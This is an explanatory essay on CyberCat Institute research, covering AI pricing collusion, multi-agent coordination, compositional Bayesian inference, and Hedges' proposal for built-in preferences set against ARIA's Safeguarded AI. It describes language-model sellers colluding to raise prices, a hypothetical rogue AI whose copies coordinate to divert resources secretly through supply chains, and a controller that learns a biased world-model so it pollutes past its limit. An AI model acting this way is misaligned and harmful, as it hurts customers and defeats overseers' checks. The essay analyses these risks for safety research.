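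Another construction in the paper suggests a third version. One kind of image generator trains against a second network, which judges both real and generated pictures. Capucci and colleagues ensure that the same judge sees both by using a lens that copies the judge's parameters on the way forwards and adds up the corrections on the way back. With the same lens in the prisoner's dilemma, one program makes both moves, which have to match. It can get a total of 6 by cooperating or 2 by defecting, so it cooperates, even if a lone defector would get 7. If the players are sellers and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, their customers are worse off.

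### Decisions that only look independent

In December 2023, the CyberCat Institute's *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* raised this possibility for real economies. It argues that AI undermines the individuality of economic agents, because decisions that look independent may have a common source. Many firms may buy their software from one supplier, as airlines do for pricing, or there may be only one AI system, which everybody calls, as it says of GPT.

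They worry most about markets and supply chains. A modern technology product can contain hundreds of thousands of components from ten thousand suppliers, and a missing five-dollar part can stop an assembly line. They expect firms to hand over large sections of these chains to AI, although they admit that almost nothing was known at the time about how language models make economic decisions. They propose to study this by simulation. The institute's Open Game Engine lets a modeller replace the algorithm that makes a player's decisions without rebuilding the game, so the same market could contain ordinary optimisers, learning algorithms or language models.

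The argument does not show that agents with a common source lack individuality. Two copies of a program, each instructed to maximise its own seller's profit, are still two agents under the Nash product. They become one agent only if a single selection function covers both decisions. Shared software is a reason to suspect that the sellers' decisions are correlated, but the sellers need not share a goal.

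### What pricing algorithms do

The institute's main evidence comes from Q-learning. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple Q-learning programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without being told to collude. According to the post, the institute's own research found that this effect disappears when the programs train independently. That research is *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn; Zahn is affiliated with the institute.

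They simulated two sellers who repeatedly chose from 20 prices after seeing both prices from the previous round. Their collusion index is 0 when profits equal those of the competitive (Nash) equilibrium and 1 when profits equal the most the two sellers could earn together. Programs that trained together averaged between 0.70 and 0.87 on this index, depending on costs. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other punished it, and both gradually returned to the high price.

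The researchers then paired programs from separate training runs that differed only in their random starting points. On average, collusion disappeared and the sellers made competitive profits. Each program had learned to deal with one particular rival, and its threats and responses didn't match those of a new one. When the new rival also had different costs, the index was on average 72% lower than in training.

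"Vanishes" is accurate only if the programs stop learning. When they went on learning in the new market, they recovered a fairly high level of collusion. This is very slow, since the original training took more than two million rounds on average, or almost four years for a seller that changes its price every minute. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can, in some runs, learn to collude much faster, so slowness may not protect customers for long.

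Collusion also survived a change of rival when Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program see only its own last price. With so little information, the programs had to learn simpler strategies, and in markets with higher costs these also kept profits high against rivals they had not trained with. The researchers conclude that regulators should look for coordination in the design of algorithms. This supports the institute's concern about suppliers, because a common supplier can coordinate the design without any contact between the sellers. It could even sell them all the same trained program, so that programs that had trained against each other would meet again in the market. In the experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), every participant could use an identical program.

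Evidence from real markets is consistent with this. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites research on German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This finding doesn't show whether the two stations had the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also reports little evidence that firms use Q-learning much, so experiments with language models may be a better guide to the markets the institute has in mind.

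### Language models as sellers

Sellers can collude without sharing anything. Suppose two sellers play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. Each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ ≥ ½. If one seller has a δ of 0.3, it does better by defecting, so cooperation breaks down however patient the other seller is.

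Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this reasoning on sellers run by the language model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient sellers charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about past prices. A patient language model paired with a Q-learning program raised prices by only 2% to 8%. But a large and a small model together charged 21% more, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. These results suggest that differences between sellers often protect competition, as the institute would expect, but that not all differences do.

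Lee's experiment is harder to reconcile with the institute's view. He simulated markets of four sellers over 200 rounds, running each of 11 combinations of cheap models from four companies 20 times. Markets with only Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make, and those with only Gemini sellers captured 72%. The figure was 24% for DeepSeek markets and zero for GPT markets. So a common supplier led to strong collusion in two cases and to no profitable collusion in a third. The GPT sellers weren't competing, though, since their prices drifted above even the monopoly price, which hurt customers without enriching the sellers. Mixing the models made no significant difference on average, and only markets with one seller from each company were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. It would be more useful for a regulator to know which models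 are in a market than whether they are the same.

### When separate agents do worse

The institute treats individuality as something worth protecting. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied situations where individuality was a handicap. They gave AI agents 77 scenarios in which several users had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had a separate agent running on the same model. With the computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't.

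This resembles the two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, because one agent that considers everybody's interests can make trade-offs that separate agents miss. But the separate agents failed for more mundane reasons than defection. In larger teams many agents never acted, and in group bookings an agent often completed the order before reading a message about what someone else wanted. Better instructions could reverse the result. At the clinic, they raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

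The experiment also counts against the idea that everybody who calls the same model is dealing with one agent, because the separate agents were copies of one model and failed to act as one. Copies can still choose too similarly to work well together. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide their requests between two resources, and a group could finish all its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When the researchers gave each agent a different random number, the total number of requests for A hardly changed, but the choices within groups became more varied and nine of 24 groups finished all their jobs. The institute was therefore right that copies may not make independent decisions, but correlated choices can make a group coordinate badly as easily as they can make it collude.

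Whether it is good to have a single decision-maker depends on whose interests it serves. The single agent at the clinic served all the patients who called. A single agent that set prices for all the sellers in a market would serve the sellers, and customers would pay more the better it did its job.

The institute's post ends with a hypothetical scenario in which a single AI makes decisions that are supposed to be independent and has "gone rogue", meaning that it pursues a goal nobody intended. Because it could collude with itself, it could do things that separate and fairly rational agents never would. The simplest outcome would be economic chaos, which the writers consider extremely bad but recoverable, since the AI would destroy the institutions that gave it power. They think it would be much worse if the AI quietly diverted resources to a secret goal over many years. They argue that supply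 chains can hide this kind of diversion, just as they hide forced labour in the electronics industry today and hid the American purchases for the first nuclear weapons.

A rogue AI of this kind would need its many copies to share a goal and coordinate their actions. The copies in *Worse Together* coordinated badly on their own but improved with a leader. Claude teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent when an extra agent directed the others and ranked jobs by value. Poor coordination is therefore weak protection against this scenario, since one more agent with the right instructions overcame it in small teams.

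## Learning, inference and safety built into a system's design

In March 2024 Hedges proposed research on building agents whose design rules out dangerous goals. This would be an alternative to trusting copies of a rogue AI to coordinate badly. A month earlier, his post *Passive Inference is Compositional, Active Inference is Emergent*, written for the CyberCat Institute, had presented a theory of learning that makes the task look harder, because it suggests that a learning system's behaviour may not follow from its parts. The post describes unfinished work with Toby Smithe, who studies the mathematics of the brain. It is largely Hedges's own reading of Smithe's doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), and moves the emphasis from neuroscience to computing and AI.

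### Running a process backwards

A Markov kernel is a conditional probability distribution treated as a process. For each input x, it gives the probability P(y | x) of every output y. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a blood marker appears in 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones. A test is positive for 80% of people with the marker and 10% of people without it. The disease-to-marker kernel and the marker-to-test kernel compose by averaging over whether the marker is present. An ill person tests positive with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and a healthy person with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

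A doctor who sees a positive result has to reason from the result back to the illness. The Bayesian inverse of a kernel goes from outputs to inputs using Bayes' law, P(x | y) = P(y | x)P(x)/P(y). It depends on a prior P(x), what the doctor believed before the test. Inverting the whole process at once gives a probability of illness of 0.1 × 0.73/(0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.24) = 0.073/0.289, or about 0.253.

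The doctor can also invert one stage at a time. For a kernel φ from X to Y, a kernel ψ from Y to Z and a prior π on X, the chain rule for Bayesian inversion is

(φ ; ψ)†_π = ψ†_(π;φ) ; φ†_π.

The semicolon means "and then", the dagger marks an inverse, and π;φ is the prior on Y that results from running π through φ. In the example, the rule takes four steps:

1. Carry the prior forwards. The share of people with the marker is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.
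2. Invert the test with that prior. After a positive result, the marker is present with probability 0.27 × 0.8/0.289 ≈ 0.7474.
3. Invert the first stage. The probability of illness is 0.09/0.27 ≈ 0.3333 with the marker and 0.01/0.73 ≈ 0.0137 without it.
4. Average the two. 0.7474 × 0.3333 + 0.2526 × 0.0137 ≈ 0.253, as before.

As in a lens, the prior has to go forwards before the inference can go back. If the doctor had skipped step 1 and assumed that half of all people have the marker, the answer would have been 0.298.

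Hedges conjectured the rule in 2019 while talking to Smithe, who proved it a few months later and wrote up the proof as *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (2020). Hedges says that a few people already knew the rule, but that he and Smithe could not find it written down in any one place. A gap remained for observations that the prior makes impossible. Bayes' law divides by zero there and any answer is allowed, so two correct inverses can disagree. In *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference*, Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe (2023) proved the rule for all other observations. They then made the set of allowed observations depend on the prior, which excludes the impossible ones.

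The rule covers stages that follow one another. Smithe and Perin (2025) point out in *AutoBayes* that it does not always hold for processes that run side by side, because each separate inverse uses only its own part of the prior. Suppose two people in a household are always either both ill or both well, and both test positive. Separate inversion gives each of them a 0.253 probability of being ill. Inverting the joint process gives 0.1 × 0.73²/(0.1 × 0.73² + 0.9 × 0.24²), or about 0.507. So even passive inference is not always compositional for parallel processes.

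### Learning to infer, and learning to predict as well

Exact inversion is very hard when there are many variables. Programmers therefore give each stage an adjustable approximate inverse, often a neural network, and train it to come close to the exact one. Hedges calls inference passive when the forward kernels stay fixed and only the inverses learn. In active inference, the system learns to predict and to infer at the same time. His claims have very different standing:

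| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The inverses of the stages compose into the inverse of the whole | Theorem |
| Approximate inverses converge to the exact one if the last stage trains first | Hedges calls the proof easy and names the method |
| They also converge if all stages train at the same time | Conjecture |
| Learning prediction and inference together can fail to reach true beliefs | Conjecture |
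| The resulting emergent behaviour may produce intelligence | Speculation |

The test stage should finish training before the disease stage starts, because the disease stage trains on the markers that the test stage infers. The test stage can learn to infer markers without the disease stage.

If the first conjecture is true, all the stages can train in parallel. The conjecture looks plausible in the example, because the test stage's current answers affect only how often the disease stage trains on each marker result, and the correct answers, 0.333 and 0.014, don't depend on that frequency. But an inverse too simple to get both right would have to compromise, and the best compromise would keep changing until the test stage settled.

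Smithe and Perin later worked out how the training losses combine. The total is the last stage's loss plus the earlier stage's average loss over the values the last stage infers. Suppose the test stage has a loss of 0.2 and infers a marker with probability 0.75, while the disease stage has a loss of 0.4 with a marker and 0.8 without. The total is 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.7. If the test stage then cuts its own loss to 0.15 by inferring a marker only half the time, the total rises to 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.75. Stages that each lower their own loss can therefore raise the total, at least for a while. Smithe and Perin expect software to correct for this, but they left the software for later, and their result settles neither conjecture.

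Active inference adds a second dependence. While the system still estimates that half of healthy people have the marker, it passes on a prior of 0.54 instead of 0.27, and the test stage trains towards 0.90 instead of 0.75. Hedges and Smithe think the problem is that later stages depend on earlier predictions in this way. The mathematics in *AutoBayes* contains the same dependence. This confirms that the stages interfere with each other, but not that they end up with false beliefs.

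Missing data can also easily produce false beliefs. Suppose a system sees only test results and comes to believe that 27% of ill people and 27% of healthy people have the marker. It correctly predicts that 28.9% of tests will be positive, so further test results won't correct it. But after a positive test it still puts the probability of illness at 0.1. This failure would occur without any composition, so an experiment on the conjecture would have to rule it out. If the predictions do become accurate, there is also a remedy, which is to freeze them and train the inverses in order. The conjecture is most convincing for systems that keep learning everything at once.

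### A proposal for general intelligence

Hedges puts what he calls a positive spin on the expected failure. If active inference is not compositional, it is emergent in his sense, and he hopes that emergent learning is the source of intelligence and creativity, since "there aren't many other places that they could be hiding". He is arguing by elimination from a very incomplete list. A system that doesn't behave like the sum of its parts may just as well perform worse than they do, as many of the teams of agents in the previous section did.

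Hedges then adds an idea he attributes to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that a prediction can serve as a command. When the prediction "my arm will rise" reaches the arm muscles, they make it true by raising the arm. Hedges imagines many such devices in a hierarchy, with both senses and muscles at the bottom. Predictions travel down and become more concrete, while inferences travel up and become more abstract. By acting and observing the results, the system learns a model of its environment, including any similar systems in it. He expects it to learn sequences, then sequences of sequences, and to change more slowly at the higher levels. He thinks it is at least plausible that the mammalian cortex works like this, but notes that he is not a neuroscientist.

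He concludes that "deep variational reinforcement learning" is all that general intelligence requires and the only conceptually plausible route to it. He uses the phrase for the hierarchy just described, with neural networks as the approximate inverses and an environment that provides rewards. Hedges calls these claims "hot takes" and says that none of his collaborators is as optimistic. He is the only one among them who believes that hand-written symbolic methods have no essential role.

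Later evidence counts against the word "only". In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann cites a test in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. The testers estimated that this would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Language models learn by predicting text and then from rewards, which fits part of Hedges's picture, but without a trained Bayesian inverse at every stage. In the short term, Hedges had a more modest plan to build small prototypes of passive inference and check that the theory works in practice.

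### Preferences that training cannot change

The safety proposal came from a different line of work, geometric deep learning, in which designers build the symmetries of their data into a network. For example, a layer might turn a two-pixel image (x₁, x₂) into (ax₁ + bx₂, cx₁ + dx₂), and the designer wants the outputs to swap whenever the inputs do. This holds for every image only if c = b and d = a, so the designer builds the layer with two weights instead of four. With a = 3 and b = 1, the layer turns (2, 5) into (11, 17) and (5, 2) into (17, 11). The outputs will still swap with the inputs whatever values training gives a and b.

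In *Position*, Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) extended this method from symmetries, which can always be undone, to irreversible operations and to structures such as lists and trees. They call the result categorical deep learning. They aim to connect the constraints a network must satisfy to the operations that implement the network. In one of Hedges's examples, a designer could build a programming language's grammar into a network that processes code.

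The paper made Hedges think of preferences. In *Learning with Invariant Preferences*, the CyberCat Institute's proposal, he imagines architectures with a mathematical proof that the trained system will bring about or avoid certain states of the world, "no matter what it learns". He sees this as a first line of defence that would complement methods such as supervising a system after its release. Other people would still have to decide which states are good.

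He also suspects that preferences need the coalgebraic half of the theory, because they concern what comes out of a network. Symmetries of images, which concern what goes in, are algebraic. A coalgebra unfolds a state, for example into an output and a next state, much as a chatbot produces an answer one word at a time.

The two-pixel layer's guarantee relates outputs to inputs, and a designer can check it without knowing anything about the world. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) goes beyond symmetry, with algorithms that derive an architecture from a logical specification. Such a specification might require a network to treat "A and B" exactly like "B and A". Both guarantees are still far from a built-in preference for a warm room, because they constrain the network's answers and such a preference concerns the room itself.

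Hedges says the research would have to start with the difference between preference, which actions optimise, and loss, which machine learning optimises. A heating controller might have a low loss because it predicted last winter's temperatures well, but still fail to keep the room at 20°C this winter. Even a system that ranks its actions correctly may choose a worse one. One common rule, softmax, chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If the better of two actions is worth 2 and the other is worth 1, the system chooses the worse one 27% of the time.

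The more serious limit, which Hedges admits, is that an agent acts on its world-model even when that model is wrong. Suppose the architecture guarantees that a controller always chooses the action it expects to bring the room closest to 20°C. If the controller mistakes the air conditioner's switch for the heater's, it will turn on the air conditioner in a cold room, and the proof about its preferences will still be valid.

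Hedges also worries that an agent might systematically deceive itself for long-term gain, as many people do. Ordinary training could cause this. For example, a factory controller's architecture might block any action predicted to release more than 5 units of pollution, when the most profitable action releases 8. If training rewards profit, it will favour a world-model that predicts 4 for that action over one that predicts 8, and the controller will pollute without any change in its preferences. If the preferences were held fixed, the self-deception would occur in the part of the system that can still learn.

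The CyberCat Institute had no funding for the project in March 2024. In September 2025 the post was still the newest of three listed under "AI safety" on the institute's blog.

### Learned and engineered world-models

Hedges contrasts his approach with that of David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Hedges writes that one could impose a world-model built by human engineers, but that this would be a monumental task. He is more hopeful about agents that learn their world-models by methods with proofs of accuracy. He points to "off-policy" reinforcement learning, in which an agent can explore by one rule while improving another. This helps the agent explore but does not make what it learns accurate in other settings. The Q-learning sellers in the previous section were also off-policy learners, and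 what they had learned about one rival was useless against another.

The contrast is also less sharp than Hedges suggests. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, insists that people cannot hard-code the language for describing the world. He wanted AI systems to help experts build the models, and teams of people to audit them. The difference is that people could read his world-models and look for mistakes. The safety requirement would be an explicit statement about such a model, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. A "gatekeeper" would then check a proof that the AI system met this requirement. Hedges says that invariant preferences will be necessary whichever kind of world-model prevails. But if a gatekeeper can check the trained system from outside, the system's architecture does not have to fix its preferences.

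ARIA's programme has since moved away from Hedges's proposal. In November 2025 it dropped the strand closest to his, which was meant to train networks that people could verify. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for that strand went to mathematical tools. Most of the teams of category theorists also left the main project that autumn, according to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a blog post by a mathematician who knows many of them. Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director in spring 2026.

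Under Ammann's plan of May 2026, the programme has AI agents produce software and other artefacts, along with proofs that these are correct, starting with cybersecurity. It has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. The plan still includes world-models, and the researchers are still looking for a common mathematical framework in which people and AI agents can write them. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple compares an unsafe AI to uranium in a containment vessel. On this view, people need to prove only that what comes out of the vessel is safe, not that the AI itself is.

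### Whether a guarantee can survive emergence

A system can be unpredictable in most respects and still stay within a limit, so a proof about the parts of an intelligent system may be useful even if intelligence is emergent.

In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) show how such limits compose. Each part comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. The part must start in a safe state, stay in safe states as long as the assumption holds, and keep its guarantee whenever it is in a safe state. For instance, a valve guarantees water at no more than 60°C if its supply stays below 80°C, and a heating pipe is safe if its water stays below 65°C. Together they are safe with any supply below 80°C. If the pipe were safe only below 55°C, both parts would still meet their own specifications, but the proof for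 the whole would fail. Capucci and Myers express the parts and the wiring between them as lenses, and prove that the guarantees hold for the whole system whenever the wiring meets every part's assumption.

A neural network could control the valve and learn freely, provided that something in the design kept the water below 60°C. Any emergent behaviour would then stay within that limit, which shows that guarantees and emergent intelligence are compatible in principle.

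It doesn't help with invariant preferences, because those concern states of the world that the agent knows only through its beliefs. Hedges and Smithe conjecture that active inference can fail to reach true beliefs even in an environment that never changes. If they are right, Hedges's route to general intelligence leads to systems whose world-models nobody can prove accurate by checking the parts. This is in tension with his safety proposal, which needs accurate world-models. He proposed the two in posts written a month apart.

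Treating predictions as commands makes this worse. Suppose a designer fixes the prediction "the room is at 20°C" as an invariant preference, and the sensor reads 17°C. The system can remove the mismatch by heating the room or by inferring that the sensor is faulty. The second option is the self-deception that worried Hedges. A proof that the prediction never changes would not prevent it, so the designer would also need a guarantee about how the system treats its evidence.

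Smithe has looked for guarantees within active inference. In *Structured Active Inference* (2024), which announces work in progress, he proposes writing agents' goals as formal statements and their policies as programs that a computer can check. An agent could pursue a goal only after someone had certified it as safe within stated bounds. He describes the certificate as coming from the kind of world-model Dalrymple wanted, so it too would be only as good as that model.

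ARIA's newer plan avoids part of the problem by checking what an AI produces instead of the AI itself. The AI can have any beliefs and any emergent abilities, as long as the only thing that leaves containment is a program with a valid proof that it meets its specification. Somebody still has to get that specification right, and the output has to be something a computer can check, such as a firewall, which rules out ordinary conversation with a chatbot.
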